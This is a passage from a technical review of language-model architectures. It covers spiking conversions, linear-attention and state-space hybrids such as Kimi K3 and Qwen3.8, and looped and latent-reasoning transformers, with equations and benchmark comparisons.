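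Much of SDLLM's method concerns how to round activations without losing the most important information, and a second part reduces the number of spikes. A common way of rounding to four bits assigns the lowest activation to 0 and the highest to 15, so the many values near zero end up in the middle and need seven or eight spikes each. SDLLM instead represents zero with no spikes and uses positive and negative spikes for values on either side. In the layers that compute queries, keys and values, this reduced the average from 7.5 spikes to 1.8 and halved the number of time steps. Matterhorn also takes advantage of the many values near zero, but uses a different spike code. SDLLM uses an estimated 0.67 joules, compared with 3.97 for an ordinary four-bit network, again based on an operation count.

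Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeMLLM*, extended conversion to models that process both images and text. When they converted the largest, Qwen2-VL-72B, performance fell by an average of 1.19 per cent compared with the 16-bit original. They gave text tokens more time steps than image tokens, because text representations change more from layer to layer and are more sensitive to rounding. They also designed an accelerator, which they report has 9 times the throughput and 26 times the power efficiency of a GPU. The accelerator is a specialised circuit for low-precision numbers, while the GPU is a general-purpose chip running at 16 bits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to spikes.

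These two models show that size is not a major obstacle to conversion. If the spikes only re-encode the activations of a quantised network, any model that still works after rounding to a few bits can become a spiking model.

### Models that learn with spikes

Training a model with spikes from the beginning is a harder test. BiSpikCLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, starts from random values but learns from an ordinary OPT transformer as its teacher. Its queries, keys and values are all binary spikes. To compare two tokens, it counts the positions where the query and key both spike, and a spiking neuron then turns the count into an all-or-nothing attention weight. This replaces softmax, and attention needs no floating-point multiplication.

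After four time steps, BiSpikCLM averaged 42.2 per cent on the same eight tests as SpikeGPT, while OPT-1.3B scored 49.7. Guo and colleagues report that their models reach 83 to 95 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary models. Guessing would score 34 per cent, however, so the largest BiSpikCLM keeps only about half of OPT's advantage over chance. It trained on 10 billion tokens, against OPT's 180 billion, but it also learned from its teacher model's attention and internal activations. The smaller token count therefore has the same limitation as the 2 per cent claimed for SpikingBrain.

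The researchers estimate that BiSpikCLM uses 10.6 per cent as much energy as OPT. Their figures imply about half a picojoule per operation for both models, so the saving comes entirely from performing fewer operations. The estimate includes the energy used for arithmetic but not for moving data.

The one-spike models of September 2026 are trained without a teacher model. They use a form of time-to-first-spike coding that also covers negative numbers. A spike before the middle of the time window represents a positive value, and a later spike represents a negative one. The largest model follows the design of GPT-2 XL and has 1.5 billion weights.

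The spiking model averaged 49.5 per cent on eight tests, close to the 51.6 per cent of the original GPT-2 XL. It fell further behind in predicting text, with perplexity on Wikipedia articles rising from 20.4 to 26.6 and accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, dropping from 51.2 to 39.4 per cent. The one-spike paper attributes this to small errors in spike timing that accumulate over a long passage, whereas multiple-choice questions are short and their answers differ clearly in probability. The comparison may favour the spiking model, because it was trained on a collection of educational web pages newer than the original GPT-2's training data.

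Most neurons in these models fire, with an average of 0.8 spikes per neuron in the version based on BERT, an older model for classifying text. The paper uses this number to compare spiking models with one another and states that it doesn't show that a whole spiking system uses less energy than an ordinary network. Its energy figure leaves out weight storage, communication between cores and the circuits that measure spike times. On digital chips, these can account for most of the energy used, and their energy use doesn't fall in proportion to the number of spikes.

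NSLLM is a spiking framework whose developers paired it with an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Its language models use a recurrent design related to SpikeGPT's. The one-spike paper lists results on four tests for NSLLM, its own model and GPT-2 XL, all in the same size class. NSLLM averaged 47.4 per cent, the one-spike model 52.3 and GPT-2 XL 52.1. On one of the tests, Winogrande, both spiking models scored about 51 per cent, close to the 50 expected from guessing, while GPT-2 XL scored 58. A dedicated accelerator can make such a model more efficient to run, but it doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

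The table compares the models by origin. Scores are percentages, and because the tests differ, they are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Weights | Origin | Score | Parent or closest ordinary model | Basis of energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeGPT | 216 million | From scratch | 34.3 | 38.6 (OPT-125M) | Counted |
| SpikingBrain 1.0 | 7 billion | Converted | 65.8, before spikes | 74.2 (Qwen2.5-7B) | Counted |
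| SpikingBrain 1.0 | 76 billion | Converted | 73.6, before spikes | 75.3 (Qwen2.5-7B) | – |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Converted | 63.5 | 65.9 (Qwen3-4B) | Simulated circuit |
| SDLLM | 7 billion | Converted | 66.4 | 70.4 (LLaMA2-7B) | Counted |
| BiSpikCLM | 1.3 billion | Distilled | 42.2 | 49.7 (OPT-1.3B) | Counted |
| One-spike GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | From scratch | 49.5 | 51.6 (GPT-2 XL) | Spikes counted |

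None of the energy figures in the table was measured on a chip. The language model on Loihi 2 did run on real hardware, but it isn't a classic spiking network.

### Distance from the leading models

Open models such as Kimi K2 have about a trillion weights, 13 times as many as the largest SpikingBrain model and 200 times as many as SpikingBrain 2.0. Kimi K2 is nearly 700 times as large as the largest model in the table that was trained from scratch with spikes.

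The gap in ability is also wide, though it doesn't show in averages over easy tests. SpikingBrain2.0 scores within a few points of its parent on general knowledge, but after instruction training it solved 52 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 72 per cent for Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, its best version scored 47 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Pan and colleagues attribute the AIME gap mainly to having too few difficult training examples, and the last round of distillation did raise the score from 33 per cent. But the parent is itself a small model from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 can solve problems far harder than those in a school competition.

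## Linear attention, state-space models and their mixtures with full attention

Linear attention made SpikingBrain2.0 fast on long prompts, and several of the strongest open models now use it without spikes. Its fixed-size memory loses details that full attention keeps, so developers usually build *hybrid models*, which combine linear-attention or state-space layers with some full-attention layers.

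### Removing the softmax

To weight each earlier value, softmax takes the exponential of its key's match with the current query and divides it by the total for all keys. Linear attention skips both steps and uses the match itself as the weight:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = q_t \sum_{s \le t} k_s^{\top} v_s$$

Queries, keys and values are rows of numbers here, so the product of a key column and a value row is a table that multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value. The query now stands outside the sum. The network can therefore add up the tables as tokens arrive, before it has the queries that will read them, and store only the running total *S*:

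$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Softmax rules out this rearrangement because the exponential and the division both tie every weight to the current query, as the blogger codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Its linear layers use keys and values of 128 numbers, so each head stores 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. The work per token is also constant.

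The drawback is that entries interfere with each other. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later changes it to 7, and both statements produce the same key, of unit length. Linear attention adds the second value to the first, so a query for the variable returns 10. Values also mix when their keys are only similar, and a head whose keys have 128 numbers can have at most 128 keys that don't overlap at all.

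### Correcting old entries and letting them fade

The *delta rule* addresses this problem by correcting an old entry instead of adding to it. The layer first reads the value that its memory returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference between that value and the new one, multiplied by a write strength β:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}\,(v_t - k_t S_{t-1})$$

In the example, the memory returns 3 and the difference is 4. With β = 1, a later query returns 7, and with β = 0.5 it returns 5. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this update as one step of gradient descent on the memory's error. The layer trains its memory a little with every token, while its weights stay the same.

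The delta rule leaves outdated entries in place if no later key overwrites them. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen models, therefore multiplies the whole memory by a *gate* α, a number between 0 and 1, before each correction:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t^{\top} k_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top} v_t$$

*I* is the identity matrix, so multiplying the memory by it leaves the memory unchanged. The network calculates α and β from the current token, so it can preserve the memory within a topic and clear it when the topic changes. After 100 tokens, about 37 per cent of an entry remains if α stays at 0.99, but less than 0.003 per cent remains if α stays at 0.9.

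Zhang and colleagues introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each of the 128 rows of a head's memory its own gate. Part of the memory can then hold information across a whole document while another part tracks the last few words.

### Mamba and its successors

State-space models arrived at similar equations from control engineering, where they describe how a hidden state responds to a signal over time. Early versions for language treated every token in the same way. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the update depend on the input, which is why its authors call it *selective*. For each number *x* in a token's list, it keeps a small state *h*:

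$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

*A* is negative and learned in training, while the network calculates Δ, *B* and *C* from the current token. A large Δ replaces most of the old state with information from the new token. A Δ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the layer skips the token.

Mamba-2 (2024) reduced *A* to a single number per head. The exponential then acts as the gate α, *B* as the key, *x* as the value and *C* as the query. Mamba-2 is thus linear attention with a gate but no delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet combines the gate with the delta rule.

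### Training a recurrence in parallel

Older recurrent networks have to process tokens in order because they apply a nonlinear function to their state at every step. Linear layers only multiply the state and add to it, so two steps can be merged into one. Multiplying by *a*₁ and adding *b*₁, then multiplying by *a*₂ and adding *b*₂, is the same as multiplying by *a*₂*a*₁ and adding *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂. A program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 tokens in ten rounds, which is how Mamba trains.

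Newer designs divide the text into chunks, because that turns most of the work into the matrix multiplications that GPUs do fastest. For plain linear attention, let *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of one chunk, with one token per row:

$$O = Q\,S_{\text{old}} + (QK^{\top} \odot M)\,V, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + K^{\top} V$$

The first term of *O* reads what earlier chunks wrote to the memory. The second compares the tokens within the chunk directly, using a mask *M* to hide later tokens from earlier ones. This gives the same result as the token-by-token calculation.

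K3's software processes text in chunks of 16 tokens, which cuts the sequential steps for a million-token text from a million to 62,500. According to codepointer, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in its matrix circuits and 67 trillion outside them, so using the matrix circuits matters even more than reducing the number of steps.

The delta rule makes chunks harder to compute, because each correction depends on earlier ones in the same chunk. Programs therefore solve for a chunk's corrections together, as one small system of equations. The chunk formula also divides by products of gates, so gates close to zero can produce results outside the range of low-precision numbers. K3 keeps every gate above 0.0067 so that the matrix circuits can do this part of the calculation too.

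### What a fixed-size memory loses

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying with a counting argument. A memory of *B* bits has at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> states. After the model reads a text, its copy depends only on the memory's state, so it can reproduce at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different texts. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*<sup>*n*</sup> texts of *n* tokens, so copying all of them exactly takes at least *n* log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits. Beyond some length, therefore, a model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy every text exactly.

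A transformer does not have this limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size. The transformer finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then copies the token that follows them.

In large models, the practical difficulty is usually that keys overlap and that the network has to select what to keep before it receives the question, rather than the storage bound itself. K3's linear layers hold about 207 MiB at 16 bits per number, in principle enough for 100 million random tokens from its vocabulary of 160,000, while its longest permitted text has about one million tokens.

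Jelassi and colleagues gave language models a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Once the book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although both had been trained on the same dataset.

The delta rule repairs part of this weakness. *Kimi Linear* reports tests of small two-layer models on three tasks: writing a random sequence backwards, recalling the values stored under several keys, and tracking 64 stacks (lists in which the last item added is the first to leave). Mamba-2 failed all three. KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two tasks in about a third of the training steps. These lengths are far shorter than the million tokens that K3 accepts.

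*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examines a different weakness, the difficulty of tracking a state that changes with every token. One such task is to follow five objects through a long series of rearrangements and give their final order. An ordinary recurrent network can do this with one layer. Merrill and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no fixed number of layers lets Mamba do this for every length of series. In their experiments, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the series grew longer.

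The limit comes from the same simplicity that allows parallel training, and transformers share it. It also bears on how much hidden step-by-step computation these layers add, which matters for monitoring. Mamba's update can shrink the numbers in its state but can't exchange them. In the delta rule, a write strength of 2 and a suitable key make the matrix *I* − β*k*<sup>⊤</sup>*k* swap two rows of the memory exactly:

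$$k = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1), \qquad I - 2k^{\top}k = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2025) showed that raising the upper limit of β from 1 to 2 lets such layers solve state-tracking problems that the ordinary version can't. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which can rotate the state, for a similar purpose. However, the best-known hybrids, Kimi Linear and the latest Qwen design, keep β below 1.

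### Three linear layers to one of full attention

A few layers of full attention restore exact recall, because they can look up any earlier token. To see how few are enough, Zhang and colleagues compared several ratios of full-attention layers to other layers in small models trained with the same amount of computation. Lower perplexity is better, and the last column follows from the share of layers that keep a growing cache.

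| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on new text | KV cache relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.66 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.65 | 25% |
| 7 | 5.70 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 5.82 | 6.25% |

A ratio of one to one predicted text almost as well as three to one, so the main reason to prefer three to one is its smaller cache. Moving to seven to one would save only another eighth of the original cache and would make predictions slightly worse. The models had about 650 million active weights and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about recall in long documents. Some models use other ratios, such as seven to one in Ling 2.5.

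The smallest of the main Qwen3.8 models illustrates the saving. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* lists 64 layers, of which 48 use Gated DeltaNet and 16 full attention. Each full-attention layer has four sets of keys and values with 256 numbers each, according to *Qwen3.8 27B*, a model card for another version. At two bytes per number, one token takes

$$2 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 4 \text{ KiB per layer}$$

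The 16 layers together need 64 KiB of cache per token, or 16 GiB at the model's full text length of 262,144 tokens. If all 64 layers kept a cache, they would need 256 KiB per token and 64 GiB in total. A server running the hybrid could therefore hold about four times as many long conversations in the same memory.

The linear layers in K3 also take up a fixed amount of memory, which codepointer puts at about 222 MiB per text. K3 therefore needs less memory than a version with full attention in every layer only for texts longer than about 2,900 tokens.

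### Matched comparisons

The best evidence that hybrids can equal full attention comes from Kimi Linear. Zhang and colleagues trained a full-attention model, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and a KDA hybrid, each with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. All three used the same recipe and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table gives selected scores as percentages, and the tests from RULER down use long texts.

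| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that Kimi Linear outperforms full attention on all evaluated tasks, but their detailed results include exceptions. Full attention leads on LongBench v2 and Frames. After instruction training, it also leads on the coding test EvalPlus and scores slightly higher than Kimi Linear on LiveBench. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid has a lower long-text average than full attention. Replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers can therefore improve or harm recall, depending on the linear layer.

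Kimi Linear's speed advantage also depends on the length of the text. It processes prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the full-attention model, but processes a million tokens 2.9 times as fast. After a million tokens, it generates text 2.2 times as fast when each model handles one text at a time. Its smaller cache leaves room for larger batches, which raises the advantage to the sixfold figure in the abstract.

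A series of smaller training runs gives an estimate of the saving in training. *Kimi Linear* reports these fitted curves, where *L* is the loss and *C* is computation in petaFLOP/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations:

$$L_{\text{full}} = 2.3092\, C^{-0.0536}, \qquad L_{\text{hybrid}} = 2.2879\, C^{-0.0527}$$

In the range tested, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation as the hybrid to reach the same loss. But the hybrid's loss falls slightly more slowly as computation increases, and the two curves would cross at roughly 30,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights would use that much computation after training on about four trillion tokens.

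The exponents differ too little to predict with any confidence that the curves will cross. The researchers tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, so the experiment may understate the hybrid's gain. Still, it doesn't show that the hybrid's saving of about 14 per cent of the computation persists in the largest models.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a second comparison, using models with 25 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, trained on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of nine tests, with EvalPlus again the exception. It averaged 53.8 per cent, compared with 49.9 for full attention.

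The Qwen team also tested a hybrid whose other layers used ordinary attention limited to the last 128 tokens. It averaged 51.2 per cent, so about a third of the improvement appeared without linear attention. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't show which component causes each gain.

Moonshot and the Qwen team disagree about whether the remaining full-attention layers should include signals for token position. Moonshot removed the signals and relied on KDA to track word order. The Qwen team tried this and found little difference in initial training, but after later training the model more often failed to stop writing, so the team kept the signals.

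### Adoption in Qwen and Kimi K3

Alibaba used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The largest open Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion of them active. Its 92 layers are arranged in 23 groups, each with three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer.

Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted version of this model, scored 92.9 per cent on a test of finding eight similar items in a text of 256,000 tokens. It reports 93.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A model can therefore have strong recall over long texts when only a quarter of its layers use full attention.

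K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention with a compressed cache. Moonshot AI says in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beats the other models the company tested.

Outside rankings from the same period were similar. According to codepointer, K3 scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked fourth of 580 models. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 55.7. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 very near the frontier at release, and second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents.

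K3 performs well on long texts and has weaker results elsewhere. Moonshot AI reports 74.7 per cent on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 per cent without tools, while Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3.

No otherwise identical version of K3 with full attention exists, so we can't tell from these scores whether KDA made the model better or worse. Moonshot estimates that K3 converts training computation into ability 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. It credits this gain to KDA, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. If KDA contributed the factor of 1.16 measured in Kimi Linear, the other changes would account for a factor of almost 2.2.

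### Reasons to keep full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then abandoned it. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, used it in seven of every eight layers, but MiniMax-M2, from October 2025, used full attention in every layer. The company reported in a post explaining the decision that its hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests such as MMLU, but larger versions had clear weaknesses in reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

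MiniMax also gave practical reasons. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and its software was less mature, especially for *prefix caching*, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text. A server can cut a KV cache after any token, but a linear layer's memory mixes all tokens together, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy.

Moonshot had the same problem with KDA and contributed a fix to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It now reports that more than 90 per cent of the input its service receives for coding work is already in the cache. This largely answers MiniMax's objection about caching, at least for a company willing to build the software.

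The objection about reasoning is harder to settle. MiniMax's hybrids didn't use the delta rule and had half the share of full-attention layers that K3 and Qwen3.8 have, so the newer models may not share their weaknesses. K3's results count against the view that hybrids can't reason well at scale. But the losses MiniMax found appeared only in larger models, so the matched comparisons, which used models of 25 and 48 billion weights and mostly standard tests, could have missed similar losses.

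DeepSeek has shown that full attention can work with a much smaller cache. Its method, multi-head latent attention, stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values of every head from it. K3 uses this method in its full-attention layers, where it needs 1,152 bytes per token instead of the 49,152 that separate keys and values for 96 heads would take. This compression shrinks the cache about 43-fold, while replacing 69 of the 93 layers with KDA shrinks it by a further factor of 3.9 at most.

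DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in 2025, reduces the work of reading the cache. A small *indexer* gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention step then uses only the highest-scoring ones, 2,048 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The cache still holds every token, so a later query can use a token that earlier ones skipped. However, the indexer can miss a relevant token, and its work still grows with the square of the text's length.

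Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026 as a preview of Qwen4, combines sparse and linear attention. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet. The fourth uses sparse attention with an indexer that scores blocks of tokens instead of single tokens, which reduces the computation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that, at a million tokens, this attention step runs 7.6 times as fast as full attention when processing input and 4.9 times as fast when generating output. Alibaba first trained the model with full attention in these layers and switched to the sparse version in a later stage.

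## Looped transformers and reasoning in hidden states

A standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing the next token. For problems that need more steps, models write a *chain of thought*, the text they produce while working towards an answer. Each written token then passes through all the layers again. But a token chosen from 160,000 possibilities carries only about 17 bits of information, while the hidden state behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers.

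Designs for *latent reasoning* do more of the computation in hidden states. A looped transformer computes for longer before each token but still writes its chain of thought. A full-bandwidth transformer still writes every token but also passes its hidden state to the next step. Coconut departs furthest from written reasoning because it replaces some written steps with hidden states that people can't read directly.

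### Four passes through 20 layers

Suppose a network has 20 layers and sends each token through all of them four times.

| Network | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Sets of keys and values per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, one pass | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 layers, four passes | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 layers, one pass | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Compared with an ordinary 80-layer network, the loop saves only the memory for the weights. It doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a layer receives different input on each pass and so produces different keys and values. According to Raschka, sharing one cache between the two passes of Nanbeige4.2-3B halved the cache but made the model worse.

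Some designs vary the number of passes by token. The Universal Transformer (2018) could stop earlier for some tokens than for others, and Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) trains a small router to set how many passes each token gets.

### More passes for harder problems

Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens to test how much extra passes help. It has two initial layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two final layers. The researchers varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could choose the number later. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, level off after about eight passes, while scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval) improve with more.

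The model clearly beat a version of itself without loops on GSM8K. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) shows that it compares less well with other models. It did better in mathematics and programming than two 2024 versions of OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many weights, but worse than the version released in November 2024. On general knowledge, it only matched the first OLMo. Its training data contained unusually little general web text, which may explain part of this pattern.

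These baselines have more weights but use far less computation per token. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary one trained with the same amount of computation, and puts the fair baseline for Geiping's model at 112 billion weights. That figure is too high because it multiplies all 3.5 billion weights by 32, when only the middle block repeats. About 50 billion is more accurate. Either way, the results show that loops can make good use of few weights, but they don't show that loops save computation.

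### Comparisons with equal computation

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated pass by training 116 small models. Most ran 20 layers per token, but those with more passes had fewer distinct layers. The researchers found that a looped model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with this many weights:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46}\, N_{\text{looped}}$$

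Here *r* is the number of passes, and the two terms on the right count the weights outside and inside the loop. The exponent would be 1 if each pass were as useful as a new set of layers, and 0 if repetition were useless. With an exponent of 0.46, four passes make the looped weights as useful as about 1.9 times as many ordinary weights, but use four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million weights therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The looped model was still behind by a similar margin in another run that used about 20 times the computation of the largest earlier ones.

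Loops do better in a mixture of experts, where a developer can add weights without adding much computation. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions, uses this to compare looped and ordinary networks with the same computation per token, total weights and KV cache size. In one example, both networks have 12 layers, and the looped one runs the middle six twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers shortened the list of numbers representing each token from 1,280 to 1,056. They raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights, and adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache the same size.

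The looped models reached lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion weights. *SMELT* estimates from curves fitted to these runs that looping saves 7 to 10 per cent of training computation at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 15 to 18 per cent at 10<sup>21</sup>. The uncertainty is large, with intervals running from 8 to 28 per cent at the higher budget. Models with two passes also did better than those with three or four, because each extra pass required a narrower model.

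The extra experts seem to explain much of the difference between the two studies. *SMELT* cites an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, who looped a mixture of experts at equal computation without restoring the lost weights. Their looped model had a higher loss than the ordinary mixture of experts. Looping improves some abilities more than others. In a 2025 study that Raschka describes, it improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much a model could memorise.

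Gao and colleagues compared their looped model, Loopie, with a baseline at equal training time instead of equal operations. Loopie has 20 billion weights, 2 billion of them active, and runs each of its 27 layers twice before moving to the next. It does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the 48-layer baseline but trains equally fast, because storing fewer intermediate results leaves room to process twice as many texts at once on each chip. Gao and colleagues report that Loopie substantially outperforms the baseline. The result suggests that loops can use GPUs well, even though Loopie doesn't save operations.

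These experiments are still small. The largest *SMELT* runs used 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about as many as it would take to train a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights on 3.5 billion tokens. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes the controlled comparisons as mixed and notes that *SMELT* used proprietary data and architecture, which makes its result hard to repeat.

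### "50% to 90% less computing power"

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) wrote that studies had shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and the controlled experiments don't support the figure. *SMELT* found savings of 7 to 18 per cent within the range it tested. In the example from Schwethelm and colleagues, the looped model needed about 1.7 times as much computation as the standard model it matched.

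Kahn may be confusing computation with memory. Running the same layers twice halves the number of layers a model has to store for a given depth, and running them ten times cuts it by 90 per cent. Kahn also attributes the saving to tokens not having to pass through every layer, but a looped transformer does the full computation for its repeated layers on every pass.

### The recursive puzzle solvers of 2025

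Some of the enthusiasm for loops came from very small networks that solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has 27 million weights and two linked modules that update at different speeds. It scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which tests the ability to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the system scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, then varied its parts to see which mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points, so the two-speed design contributed little. The foundation attributed more of the score to an outer loop that repeatedly refines the answer, and to training on many altered copies of the puzzles. That training included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, so the score is weak evidence of how well the network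 would handle a new puzzle without further training.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from later in 2025, supports this account. It kept the repeated refinement, replaced the two modules with one small network, and reached about 45 per cent with 7 million weights. Gao and colleagues cite both models as signs that recurrence suits abstract reasoning. The models' results are good evidence of this for grid puzzles, but neither model uses language, and general models have since done far better on such tests. Raschka lists a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the later ARC-AGI-3.

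### Passing the hidden state to the next token

In a standard transformer, what layer 15 computes for one token is available only to layers 16 and above for later tokens. It can return to the bottom of the network only as part of a written token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, remove this restriction by combining each new token with the hidden state that the top layer produced just before it:

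$$x_t = W_H\, h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W_G\, e_t)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of the token just written, *h* is the top layer's hidden state from the previous step, and the two *W*s are learned matrices. The function σ turns the token's numbers into values between 0 and 1, which control how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than one per cent to the computation for each token. The model still writes ordinary text, but a 20-layer network that has written 100 tokens can now continue a hidden calculation through 2,000 layers, which matters for monitoring.

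The recurrence would normally force training to process tokens one after another. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the network in parallel, shifting the hidden states one position to the right, and running the text again with those states as additional input. They spent three quarters of training on ordinary single passes. When the remaining batches all used two passes, the hidden states became unstable over longer chains. Using three passes for three per cent of all batches fixed this.

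They tested the design in models with a billion weights. The table shows scores, in per cent, after instruction training. The full-bandwidth models read each prompt twice. The computation column gives the number of tokens used in pre-training multiplied by the average number of passes.

| Model and pre-training tokens | Computation | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
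| Standard, 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Full-bandwidth, 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.6 | 45.6 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| Standard, 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion | 600 billion | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| Standard, 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

The smaller full-bandwidth model roughly matches the standard model trained on twice as many tokens. It needed about 26 per cent less computation, counting its later training stages, which used three passes throughout. The larger full-bandwidth model beats the trillion-token model on three of the four tests with about 36 per cent less computation. These savings are greater than those in *SMELT*, but the baseline is weaker, because a billion-weight model learns slowly from its last few hundred billion tokens. A developer with a larger budget would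 normally train a larger model instead, and the full-bandwidth paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Coconut

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, lets a language model do part of its reasoning without producing tokens. The model uses its last hidden state as its next input, and after several such steps it returns to writing text. The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones in stages.

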